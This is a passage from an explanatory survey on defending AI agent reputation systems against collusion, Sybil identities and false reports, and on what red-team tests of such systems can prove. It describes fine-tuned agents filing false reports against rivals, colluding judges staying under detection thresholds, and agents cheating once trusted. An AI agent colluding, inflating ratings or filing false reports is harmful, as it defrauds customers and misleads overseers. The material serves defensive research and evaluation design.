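Defences against collusion and inflation change how much a rating counts, whose ratings count, or what a good score allows an agent to do. Researchers have tested several in simulations, where the defences usually reduced manipulation without stopping it. They have also proved that one large class of scoring formulas can never resist Sybil identities, while other designs can limit the damage.

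### Discounting repeated dealings

ReputationChain, the supply-chain system by Iftekhar and colleagues, combines three defences. The table compares results with and without each one:

| Defence | Measure | Without it | With it | Cost to honest participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount for repeated dealings | Colluders' average gain | 0.182 | 0.144 | Average score falls from 0.782 to 0.762 |
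| Lower weight for poorly verified identities | Inflation ratio with ten identities | 0.923 | 0.872 | None visible in the simulation |
| Slower fading for participants with more deals | Honest newcomers below the trust threshold | 36% | 17% | Not tested with attackers present |

The discount depends on c, the number of deals that two participants have done with each other so far:

pair weight = 1 / (1 + 0.8 × (c − 1))

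The first deal has a weight of 1, the second 0.56 and the tenth 0.12. The system multiplies this weight by a diversity measure, which is the number of different partners divided by the total number of deals. If the product is q, then:

strength of a success = 1 − 0.6 × (1 − q)

Failures always count in full, because otherwise colluders could use the discount to soften their own failures.

The full system reduced the colluders' gain by 0.225, from 0.369 under plain averaging. The discount accounts for about a sixth of that reduction, and the diversity measure and the other changes to the formula account for the rest.

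The formula also helps explain why 73% of colluders still passed the trust threshold of 0.65. Each success between two colluders keeps at least 40% of its strength, however often they deal with each other. In this simulation, a success at full strength pulls the score towards 0.9 on average, while one at 40% strength pulls it towards 0.66, just above the threshold.

Iftekhar and colleagues prove that the total pair weight grows only logarithmically with the number of deals, a limit similar to the one claimed for AGNT2. By their formula, 1,000 deals between the same pair have a combined weight below 9.4. But the proof only covers the pair weight before the last step of the calculation, after which the same 1,000 successes count for at least 400.

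Honest participants lose little on average, but some would lose much more. For example, if an honest supplier has done 50 deals, all with one loyal customer, its successes count at about 40% strength and its failures in full. With the simulation's honest success rate of 88%, its score would settle at about 0.59, below the threshold, compared with about 0.80 without the discounts. A stronger discount would make this worse for little benefit, since raising the 0.8 in the formula to 1.4 cut the colluders' gain only from 0.144 to 0.143.

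### Weighting identities by how well someone has checked them

ReputationChain's second defence gives each identity a confidence value between 0 and 1. The companies that run the system would set this value after checking evidence such as a business registration. A low value makes the identity's successes count for less, but failures again count in full.

The test had 80 honest participants and one attacker, whose identities had a confidence of 0.35. When the attacker used ten identities, plain averaging gave them a mean score 1.08 times that of honest participants. The full system lowered this ratio to 0.87, but 98% of the attacker's identities still passed the trust threshold.

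The defence also assumes that somebody already knows which identities deserve little confidence. If the attacker's documentation earns full confidence, the ratio returns to 0.92. In the simulation, the average score of honest participants works out at about 0.80 with or without the identity weights. But on a real platform, an honest newcomer with poor documentation would face the same discount as the attacker.

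### Letting old scores fade more slowly

Scores in ReputationChain drift back towards 0.5 over time. This can push honest newcomers below the threshold simply because they have few deals. The system therefore slows the drift as a participant completes more verified deals, V:

distance from 0.5 after d days = starting distance × e^(−0.1 × d / (1 + 0.3 × V))

For example, suppose a newcomer with five deals and a score of 0.80 goes ten days without work. Ordinary fading would lower its score to 0.61, below the threshold, while the slower fading would lower it to 0.70. The rule applies to everyone and helps established participants most. A participant with 50 deals would still score 0.78.

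In the simulation, the average newcomer's score rose from 0.66 to 0.76, but newcomers who fell below the threshold found it no easier to recover.

The same rule could help attackers, because colluders can increase V by dealing with each other. A large record also preserves an old good score after its owner stops working or sells the account. The newcomer simulation contained no attackers, so it doesn't show how much either problem would matter.

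### Looking for unusual mutual support

The discount for repeated dealings penalises honest partners because it counts only how often two agents meet. Testers could also check whether two agents favour each other more than other agents do.

This is easiest when agents judge the same work. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which AI models answer a question and then compare each other's answers two at a time. The system picks the pairs pseudo-randomly and doesn't let a model judge its own answer. It then combines the comparisons into a ranking, giving more weight to judges with better reputations.

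Random selection stops a judge from using all its votes on an ally, but it doesn't stop allies from judging each other. If ten models answer a question, each makes 30 comparisons. On average, about seven of these involve any particular ally, and the chance that none do is about 0.05%. Two colluders can therefore help each other in almost every round.

A simple test for collusion between agents A and B would compare how often each prefers the other's answers with how often other judges do. Suppose other judges prefer each agent's answers half the time. An honest judge then has about a 3% chance of preferring them at least 60 times in 100 comparisons, and the chance that two honest judges both favour each other this strongly is less than 0.1%. But a network of 50 agents has 1,225 pairs, so the test would flag about one honest pair on average. Honest agents that run on the same model may also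 share its preferences and look like colluders. A careful pair could avoid detection by favouring each other 55 times in 100.

Larin and colleagues report that their network answered 85.9% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote of the same models. Distracting or manipulative text in the prompts lowered the network's accuracy by 0.12% and a single model's by 6.2%. These results measure answer quality, so they are weak evidence about whether the network would catch judges that favour each other.

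The network's reputation formula can also penalise honest agents. A judge gains reputation when its comparisons agree with the final ranking, so an honest judge loses reputation when it is right and most of the others are wrong. New members have to pass tests in the fields they claim to know, so each identity takes some computing time to create, but an owner with one capable model could pass the tests repeatedly with copies of it.

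### Tracking who files false reports

Some systems can check whether a report was true. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) used such checks to build a reputation for the agents that report others.

In the simulations, agents marketed products on social media, competed for users as chatbots, or shared a lake as fishing companies. Agents could report rivals for breaking the rules, and a successful report removed the rival from the simulation. Half of the agents were bad, and some of these ran on models fine-tuned on unrelated harmful data, such as bad medical advice. In the social media and chatbot simulations, the fine-tuned agents filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained them to do this.

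Ye and Steinhardt's RepVote rule gives each reporter a reliability score with the same structure as the Beta rule:

reliability = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + false reports)

Each new reporter starts with a reliability score of 2/3. When agents report a target, the system adds up their scores. Once the total reaches 2/3, a small language model checks the target's recent actions. If it finds a violation, the system excludes the target. The reporters' scores then change according to whether their reports were valid.

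A single report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. After one false report, the agent's reliability falls to 2/4, so it needs support from somebody else to trigger another. But if half of an agent's reports are false, its reliability settles at 0.5, and it can keep filing false reports without losing more influence.

Counting each false report three times lowers this level. After m valid and m false reports, the score is

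(2 + m) / (3 + m + 3m) = (2 + m) / (3 + 4m)

As m grows, the 2 and the 3 have less effect and the score approaches m/(4m), or 0.25. The reporter has less influence, but again its score stops falling. Three such reporters could still together trigger a check, because their scores add up to 0.75.

The researchers' final version, EscRepVote, penalises each false report more heavily than the last. The first counts as three, the second as six, the third as nine, and so on. The total penalty then grows with the square of the number of false reports, so the score of a reporter whose reports are half false falls towards zero.

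Ye and Steinhardt prove a limit on how many false reports an agent can file while keeping its score at 2/3 or above. Out of 300 reports, the limit is 100 under RepVote, 42 if each false report counts three times, and 9 under EscRepVote. The proof covers only a single agent and assumes a check that never makes mistakes, so it doesn't apply to groups of colluding reporters.

For the experiments with fine-tuned bad agents, the table shows how well each rule removed those agents while keeping good ones. Random removal would score 1.

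| Rule | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check every report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove reporters whose reports fail the check | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing reporters after one failed report did worse than chance among the chatbots, because honest agents and the checking model both make mistakes. EscRepVote was more consistent, coming first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and attacker.

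However, EscRepVote's penalties could seriously harm honest agents over a longer period. Suppose that an honest reporter is wrong 5% of the time:

| Reports filed | Mistakes | RepVote | Each mistake counts three times | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

The property that defeats a half-false reporter also defeats an honest one with a small error rate, but more slowly. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, probably too few to reveal this. Reducing the weight of old mistakes over time would help honest reporters but also give dishonest ones another chance.

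### Why symmetric formulas cannot resist Sybil identities

These experiments leave open whether a better formula could solve the problem completely. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation formula can stop an agent from improving its rank with Sybil identities, unless the formula is trivial and gives everyone the same score. A symmetric formula, such as the Beta rule, uses only the pattern of ratings and ignores who the participants are.

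Suppose Ann and Cal have both given Ben good ratings, and Mallory has no ratings and ranks below Ben. Mallory creates a second Ann, Ben, Cal and Mallory, and has them rate each other exactly as the originals did. The network now has two identical halves. Swapping them would leave the pattern of ratings unchanged, so a symmetric formula has to give both Bens the same score. Mallory owns the second Ben, so she now has an identity that ranks as high as the real Ben.

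The same trick works on a network of any size and needs no ratings from honest agents. It could also be affordable, since copying every rating that the ERC-8004 study found on the Base blockchain would cost roughly $330 at the median fee, plus the cost of opening the accounts.

The proof assumes that the attacker can create identities and ratings freely, and that the formula uses only the ratings. Real systems can also use information that is harder to copy, such as dates. Mallory's copies would have later dates than the originals, although she could get around a minimum age by waiting. ReputationChain's identity checks and EscRepVote's checks of each report also use outside information, so the theorem doesn't rule them out, but they depend on that information being correct.

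### Flow from a trusted starting point

The theorem also doesn't apply if a system chooses one or more participants to trust from the start and measures everyone else's reputation relative to them. EigenTrust does something similar with its pre-trusted participants.

One method treats trust as water flowing through pipes. If Ann trusts Ben with up to $10, a pipe with a capacity of 10 runs from Ann to Ben. An agent's score is the largest flow that can reach it from the trusted starting point. If only two pipes lead from honest agents to an attacker's group, each with a capacity of 10, no identity in the group can score above 20. The attacker can add thousands of identities and connect them with pipes of any size, but those pipes cannot carry more water than enters the group.

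Mallory's trick fails here because the formula is no longer symmetric. She can copy the trusted starting point along with everyone else, but the flow still begins at the original. It can reach her copies only through a pipe from an honest agent to one of her identities.

However, a limit on each score doesn't limit the total. If the attacker has four identities, each may score 20. Four buyers who each look up a different identity could then entrust the attacker with $80 in total, although honest agents extended only $20 of trust to the group.

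### How AgentValve limits losses

*AgentValve* solves this by using up capacity with each payment. A buyer can pay a seller only if there is a route of trust between them with enough free capacity. The system then reserves that capacity, so no other payment can use it at the same time. What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

- Good feedback releases the capacity and adds a direct pipe from the buyer to the seller, with a capacity equal to the payment.
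- Neutral feedback, or none before the deadline, releases the capacity and adds nothing.
- Bad feedback destroys the reserved capacity permanently.

The proof follows the water argument. Any payment from an honest buyer to the attacker must pass from the honest part of the network into the attacker's part, and it reserves capacity at least equal to its value on the pipes between them. Two payments cannot reserve the same capacity, so the money at risk at any moment cannot exceed the total capacity of those pipes.

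When the researchers tested AgentValve with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, the money at risk stayed at the limit. Under two simpler systems, which scored sellers on the number or value of their good reports, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities. The test shows that the program works as designed, but it is weaker evidence that AgentValve beats other defences, because the simpler systems had no defence against Sybil identities.

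The guarantee assumes that the trusted starting points are honest and the blockchain is secure. It also covers only one moment, so an attacker can raise the limit over time by behaving well, though not by creating Sybil identities. For example, a new seller can pay a non-refundable fee of $10 for $10 of starting capacity. If it then does honest $10 jobs for ten different buyers and they all leave good feedback, honest agents' trust in the seller grows to $110, and the seller could take up to that amount by cheating.

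An attacker can also cause repeated losses if buyers don't notice the fraud before the feedback deadline, because the system then releases the capacity and the attacker can use it again. With $20 of capacity, ten unnoticed frauds could cost buyers $200. A longer deadline would give buyers more time but lock up honest sellers' capacity for longer.

### What AgentValve costs honest agents

A network with too little trust blocks honest payments. The researchers built a network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments, each worth about $12 or less. The network lacked the capacity for 44 of these, whatever the route limits. The system accepted 50 payments when it could split a payment across eight routes of up to ten steps each, and 13 when it could use only a single route of at most two steps.

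AgentValve did much better in denser networks. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents that each trusted six others, it accepted at least 99% of payments when it allowed ten steps and at least two routes. It may therefore suit a mature market better than a new one, where Sybil identities are already a problem.

Longer routes also make a form of slander more damaging. A malicious buyer can pay an honest seller and then leave bad feedback, which destroys capacity between honest agents along the route. *AgentValve* proves that, with routes of at most H steps, the attacker can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of capacity for each dollar it has paid to honest agents, or $9 per dollar with ten steps. The attacker may lose less than it paid, because it may receive something useful for its money or get a refund.

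Fees are another obstacle. At Ethereum prices, approving a common payment costs $0.04 to $0.21, which could be 4 to 21 times the amount of a typical one-cent x402 payment.

### When honesty pays more than cheating

AgentValve limits how much an attacker can take, but a trusted agent may still choose to take that amount. *Tempting the Agent* studies when an agent with a good reputation would earn more by staying honest.

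In the model, reputation brings in business. An agent can act honestly and earn a fee on the money customers entrust to it, or it can steal a share of that money, lose its reputation and start again. The platform may also require a deposit equal to a percentage of the entrusted money. The agent loses this deposit if it cheats.

Honesty pays when

extra income from cheating now ≤ value of future income after honest work − value of future income after cheating

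Future income counts for less the later it arrives, and the model subtracts the cost of doing good work.

Suppose customers entrust $1,000 to an agent. It can steal 90% of this or earn a 10% fee, and starting again costs $20. Cheating nets $880 and honest work earns $100, so cheating earns $780 more. If the agent's future is worth $1,500 after honest work and $1,000 after starting again, cheating loses it $500 in future value. This is less than the $780 gain, so cheating pays.

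With a 30% deposit, the agent loses $300 if it cheats. If tying up the money costs an honest agent $15, or 5% of the deposit, the extra income from cheating falls to $495. With the same future values, honesty is now slightly more profitable than cheating.

The paper also gives a formula for the deposit needed when an agent considers only its immediate income:

deposit rate = (share it can steal − fee rate − restart cost / largest amount entrusted) / (1 − cost of tying up the deposit)

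With the numbers above, and $1,000 as the largest amount, this gives (0.90 − 0.10 − 0.02) / 0.95, or about 82%. The formula leaves out the cost of good work, so an agent whose work is expensive would need a larger deposit. Future income reduces the deposit needed, which is why 30% was enough in the example. But a high deposit makes honest work less profitable and may lead agents to spend less on quality.

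A better reputation gives an agent more future income to lose by cheating, but also the chance to steal more money. *Tempting the Agent* gives conditions under which the second effect is stronger, so the temptation to cheat increases with reputation. A marketplace that removes all limits on its highest-rated agents could therefore be giving them the strongest reason to cheat.

Deterrence also depends on what happens to an agent's record after it cheats. If the agent keeps its identity and receives one bad rating, its score might fall only from 0.90 to 0.81, with most of its history intact. Having to start from nothing would cost it more future income. The model implies that a platform that barely lowers a proven cheat's score could deter cheating less than one that makes the cheat start again, even though new identities are cheap.

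The model assumes that the agent calculates its long-term income correctly and that scores follow the quality of its work, so it doesn't cover fake ratings. It also assumes that a cheating agent always loses its deposit. If the platform caught only half of all cheating, the expected loss would halve, but an honest agent would still pay the full cost of tying up its money. The deposit in the 82% example would then have to rise to about 173% of the money entrusted to the agent.

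## What can such an exercise establish, and what can it not?

A successful attack proves that a reputation system has a weakness under the conditions of the test. Failed attacks prove less, because they only put an upper limit on how often those particular attacks are likely to work. For example, if ten colluding agents with $5 push a bad seller above the trust threshold once, that shows the attack can work on that version of the system. If they fail, a group that includes a verifier might still succeed, or the same group might succeed on its next attempt.

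### What 100 failed attacks prove

Suppose that an attack has the same probability p of succeeding in each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of no success in 100 runs is (1 − p)^100. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295

If an attack fails in all 100 runs, testers can say with 95% confidence that it works less than about 3% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives this approximate bound, so 300 runs without a success would lower it to about 1%.

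A bound of 3% may not be reassuring if an attacker can easily try again. The bound also applies only to the attack the testers ran, with the same budget, attackers and target, so slander might still work every time if they tested only collusion.

A run of failures can be stronger evidence about an attack's success rate than a single success. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how strongly each result favours one possible success rate over another. Suppose testers want to know whether an attack works 2% of the time or only 1%. No successes in 100 runs is 2.8 times as likely at 1% as at 2%. Exactly one success proves that the attack can work, but it also slightly favours the lower rate, by a factor of 1.4, because a 2% rate would produce two successes on average.

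Testers learn very little from failed attempts when an attack rarely succeeds. If the success rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, 100 failures in 100 attempts favour the lower rate by a factor of only 1.05, while one success in 100 attempts favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.9.

### When 100 runs are not 100 tests

The 3% bound assumes independent runs, but runs often share something that makes them fail together. In the extreme case, a scripted simulation reuses its seed and repeats the same history every time. A hundred identical failures then count as one, which gives an upper bound of 95%.

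Sharing a prompt causes a milder version of this problem. If testers write ten sets of instructions for the colluders and run each set ten times, a badly worded set may fail all ten times for the same reason. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective number of runs = number of runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same prompt. With ten runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, 100 runs are equivalent to about 53 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 3% to between 4% and 6%, depending on how the testers model the correlation. If the correlation is 1, the 100 runs are equivalent to only ten, and the bound is 26%.

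Using one model for every attacker is also risky, because all the runs then share that model's weaknesses. Adding models from other companies may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one leaderboard dataset, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, so averaging the three models' forecasts is worth about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Neither study tested attacks, but attackers that run on similar models may well overlook the same opportunities.

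Agents in the same simulated market are not independent either, since they share a history. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) found that copies of one model drifted from their original behaviour as they interacted. The researchers count each interacting population as one run. A market with 100 agents is therefore one run, and testers need 100 separate markets to reach the 3% bound.

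If an adaptive attacker makes 100 attempts and adjusts each one in response to the last, Kaur likewise counts the whole campaign as a single trial. To repeat the trial, testers have to restart the attacker with no memory of the earlier campaign.

### A worked case from scientific publishing

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, by Frédéric Prost, is an example of how to separate what a simulation establishes from what it only suggests. The paper proposes MagMell, a network where researchers publish without journals and their peers' reactions determine their rank. MagMell measures how much recognition an author's papers receive and screens for signs of manipulation, such as endorsers whom few people trust. The author's score is the lowest of these signals, so inflating one doesn't help if another is low.

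In one simulation, an attacker added 20 recognitions from Sybil identities to a newcomer with one strong paper. The newcomer rose about 15 percentage points in the ranking when the score was the average of the signals, but fell 60 points when it was the minimum. However, the minimum rule was worse at ranking honest authors, with a correlation of 0.51 between rank and true quality, compared with 0.62 for the average.

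Prost sorts the results into three groups:

| Status | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Established within the model | A screen that catches the most suspicious 2% of accounts misses most of a group that makes up 5% | This follows from how the screen works |
| Suggested | Adding a fixed limit on mutual recognition pushes that group below honest authors of equal quality | This depends on how honest authors behave |
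| Cannot be concluded | MagMell would resist real attackers | The simulations used invented data and a few fixed attacks |

According to Prost, the results in the top row follow logically from the design, and the simulations only check them. The same is true of the majority limit in Cairn's simulation.

MagMell's simulations also produced a result that was harder to predict. Researchers can stake some of their reputation on a criticism of a paper, and the system later settles the stake based on how independent readers reacted. In the simulation, 98% of honest criticisms remained unsettled. Criticised papers received only 1.4 independent reads on average, compared with 79 for endorsed papers.

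In Prost's simulation, criticisms remained unsettled mainly because few people read poor papers. Even when Prost removed the tendency of criticism to drive readers away, 97% of criticisms remained unsettled. Prost lists this finding as suggested, because it depends on the assumed number of reads.

The paper makes no claims about real populations, real costs or adaptive attackers, and nobody has built MagMell yet. Prost also warns against comparing the paper's simulations with each other. The correlation between rank and quality was 0.51 in one and 0.85 in another, but the two simulations used different assumptions.

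### How endorsements can confirm themselves

Researchers in MagMell can also stake reputation on an endorsement, and they gain reputation if the paper does better than its authors' record predicts. Measuring the paper's success by its number of recognitions creates a feedback loop. An endorsement makes the paper more visible, so more people read it and some of them recognise it. The endorsement then looks accurate even if the paper is ordinary.

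Suppose that one read in ten leads to a recognition for an average paper. Without an endorsement, the paper gets 20 reads and 2 recognitions. With an endorsement, it gets 60 reads and 6 recognitions. A raw count makes the endorser look like a good judge, although readers liked the paper no more than before. Prost's correction subtracts the recognitions that the extra reads would produce anyway:

excess recognitions = recognitions − average recognition rate × reads

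In the example, this is 6 − 0.1 × 60 = 0, so the outcome gives no support to the endorsement.

The simulation included people who endorsed 30% of the papers they read, regardless of quality. With raw counts, they earned an average of 0.2% to 0.3% of their stake per endorsement, while honest endorsers earned roughly nothing. After the correction, the random endorsers lost 1.3% and the honest ones gained 1.3%.

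The random endorsers' original gain was small enough to be noise, since returns varied between seeds by up to a percentage point. The change after the correction is much clearer. Prost expects the loop to be stronger when endorsements have a larger effect on visibility, but did not test this.

Testers of an agent marketplace could make the same mistake. A recommendation brings an agent more jobs, so the agent will probably complete more of them whether or not it is any good. If testers judge raters by how many jobs the recommended agents complete, praising any agent will look like good judgement. Using the share of its jobs that each agent completes would largely avoid this.

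### Weak attackers

A system may pass a test because its attackers were incompetent, as some of the language-model colluders in earlier tests were. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, and that the make-up of the red team, the number of attack rounds and access to tools can affect the results.

Kaur recommends a positive control, a target that testers already know is vulnerable. For a reputation system, this could be a copy with its defences switched off. If the attackers cannot beat that copy, their failure against the real system is only weak evidence that its defences work.

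Testers also need to know how often the attack appears to succeed against an acceptably safe system. Suppose it appears to succeed in 90% of campaigns against vulnerable systems and 10% of campaigns against safe ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely against a safe system as against a vulnerable one (0.90/0.10).

The attackers might also beat safe systems in 85% of campaigns, perhaps because the success condition is too easy to meet. A failed campaign would then be only 1.5 times (0.15/0.10) as likely against a safe system as against an unsafe one, and even five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence of safety than one in the previous example. An attack with a high success rate is therefore not necessarily a good test.

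### Invented honest populations

Assumptions about honest participants can matter more than the choice of scoring rule. In MagMell's simulations, the correlation between rank and quality under the minimum rule ranged from 0.31 to 0.63, depending on how strongly recognition reflected a paper's quality. This range is wider than the gap between the minimum rule and the average in any scenario.

Replacing scripted participants with language models does not fully solve the problem. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) used language-model agents to repeat studies of human behaviour. The best agent scored 0.53, where 1 means perfect agreement with the human conclusions. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that models reproduced experiments with several interacting participants less well than those with one decision maker.

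These findings matter most for systems where people write the ratings or choose which agents to hire. If the real participants are agents, testers can use the same models, but they still have to guess what instructions the agents' owners will give. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) recommends varying the prompt wording and the experimental setup to see whether the results hold.

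The 3% bound does not apply to real use without some evidence that the test resembles it. As Kaur points out, the conditions that cause failures could be rare in the test and common in real use.

### Defences tuned to the test

Prost's simulations led to eight corrections to MagMell, and the main results describe the corrected design. This is a sensible way to develop a system, but the attacks that exposed the flaws are no longer an independent check on the repairs.

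Prost has set the success criteria for the next simulation in advance. Attack strategies will evolve over 100 generations, and the best one must gain less than 5 percentage points in the ranking under the minimum rule. The system must wrongly sanction fewer than 1% of honest accounts and leave fewer than half of honest criticisms unsettled. Prost expects that the current design may fail some of these criteria, including the one for criticisms.

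To avoid rewarding lucky strategies, Prost will also rerun the winners on 30 new seeds.

### Uncertain labels and honest cooperation

Outside a simulation, testers may not know which agents colluded. The flagging rule in the ERC-8004 study, for instance, had to rely on shared funding as evidence of common ownership. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish what testers want to count from what an imperfect judge counts. A difference between two measured rates may reflect the judge's errors rather than a real difference in safety.

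Suppose that 10% of the pairs of agents in a market collude. A detector catches 80% of these pairs but also flags 5% of honest ones:

share flagged = 0.80 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.5%

In another market, collusion is equally common, but honest agents often work in close teams. If the detector wrongly flags 15% of honest pairs there, the share flagged rises to 21.5%. The second market looks much more corrupt, although nearly two-thirds of its flagged pairs are honest. Testers could better estimate these errors by checking a sample of flagged and unflagged pairs by hand in each market.

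MagMell's simulations show that legitimate habits can trigger such false alarms. In one population, 30% of honest authors had an unusual trait, such as working in bursts or often returning other people's recognition. The system sent 9.5% of these authors to human review, compared with 3.5% of other honest authors. Authors with unusual traits therefore made up more than half of the honest authors sent to review.

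The false-alarm rate also depends on how much cooperation is normal. MagMell's fixed limit penalises an author when at least half of the recognitions they receive are mutual. If each honest recognition has a 20% chance of being mutual, an author with five recognitions has about a 6% chance of reaching the limit. In a small field where the chance is 40%, this rises to 32%. A collusion test should therefore include both honest teams and honest strangers, and report how many of each the defence penalises.

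### Does reputation suit language-model agents at all?

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation is fundamentally unsuited to language-model agents. If they are right, a system could resist every attack in a test and still give customers little protection.

Reputation normally protects people in two ways. A record helps them predict how someone will behave, and the prospect of a bad record gives that person a reason to behave well. Hu and colleagues argue that four features of agents undermine this:

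- **Replaceable parts:** An owner can change an agent's model, instructions, tools or memory without changing the name that carries its score.
- **A fluid persona:** A new prompt can make the same model behave very differently, and its behaviour can also drift during a long conversation.
- **Detachable memory:** The model's internal weights do not change while it works, and its owner can erase any stored memories, so a punishment may have no lasting effect on it.
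- **Easy copying:** Whitewashing takes only moments, and an owner can also copy a trusted agent and modify the copy.

The researchers illustrate the problem with punishment by imagining an agent put in a "virtual jail", which means writing into its context that it has done wrong and been punished. The agent might express regret and promise to improve, but it loses the lesson when someone clears the context.

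An agent's old record can be very misleading after a change of model. Suppose an agent has completed 98 of 100 jobs successfully, which gives it a score of 0.97 under the Beta rule. Its owner then switches to a cheaper model that fails half the time. The agent can do another 58 jobs, and fail 29 of them, before its score falls to 0.80.

One reply is that the score can belong to the owner. An owner who would lose business across all their agents has a reason to prevent bad behaviour, even if the agents don't respond to punishment. Hu and colleagues accept that this can work for current services with identifiable operators, but they expect it to become harder as agents delegate work to other agents, and impossible when an agent has no owner.

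Deposits could also give owners a reason to control their agents. The researchers concede that large enough deposits could make Sybil attacks unprofitable, but they regard this as economic regulation rather than reputation. Customers may care less about that distinction than about whether the deposit prevents fraud or pays for the damage.

A score can also apply to a fixed configuration of model, instructions, tools and memory. It then works like a machine's reliability record, which can help predict breakdowns even though nobody can punish the machine. Hu and colleagues themselves propose linking an agent's identity to its configuration and resetting its reputation after any change.

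It is unclear how small a change to an agent should reset its score. If every new memory triggers a reset, an agent that remembers its last job can never build up a record. If new memories don't trigger a reset, an owner can use them to change the agent's behaviour while keeping its score.

The objection is therefore strong against systems that attach a score only to an account name, but weaker against reputation in general. A reset makes sense only if the record of an unchanged configuration has some value. Hu and colleagues also claim that no Sybil-proof reputation formula can exist for agents, but the theorem they cite covers only symmetric formulas.

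Testers can measure how much owner scores, deposits and configuration resets each reduce losses. They could build up an agent's score, replace its model, and count the jobs it fails before customers stop hiring it. They could then repeat the test with each remedy in place.

### What should a test report state?

Reports often leave out basic information. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

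Even exact numbers can be hard to interpret if the report doesn't define what counts as a trial. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 test prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that this is a failure rate per prompt, not per response, although users receive individual responses.

For a reputation system, a report should include at least the following:

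| Topic | What to state |
|---|---|
| Target | The system's version, scoring formula, trust threshold and active defences |
| Attack | The goal, the success condition and the attackers' identities, money, time and knowledge |
| Attackers | Whether they could adapt, and their models, prompts, settings and seeds |
| Honest population | Where its behaviour comes from, and whether it includes newcomers, busy agents and honest teams |
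| Trials | What counts as one run, how many runs succeeded and failed, and what the runs had in common |
| Controls | Results against a vulnerable copy, and results without an attack |
| Labels | Who or what identified collusion, and how often those judgements were wrong |
| Side effects | How many honest agents lost work, access or standing |
| Changes | Which defences the designers adjusted after seeing the attacks, and how the new versions did against fresh attacks |
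| Limits | Which attacks the testers did not try, and which changes to the system would require a new test |

The testers should also publish records of what the agents did. *GreyZone* (2026), which examines attacks on AI applications, recommends checking outcomes against explicit criteria and using the records to explain how each outcome came about. In a collusion test, for example, an agent's promise to submit a false rating should not count as a success if the score did not change.

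The main result can be short, for example: "Ten colluding agents with $10 failed to raise a bad seller's score to 0.80 in any of 100 independent runs on version 2.1. The same agents succeeded in 92 of 100 runs with the defences switched off. The 95% upper confidence bound on this attack's success rate against version 2.1 is 3%. We did not test slander, larger groups or attackers that knew the formula."
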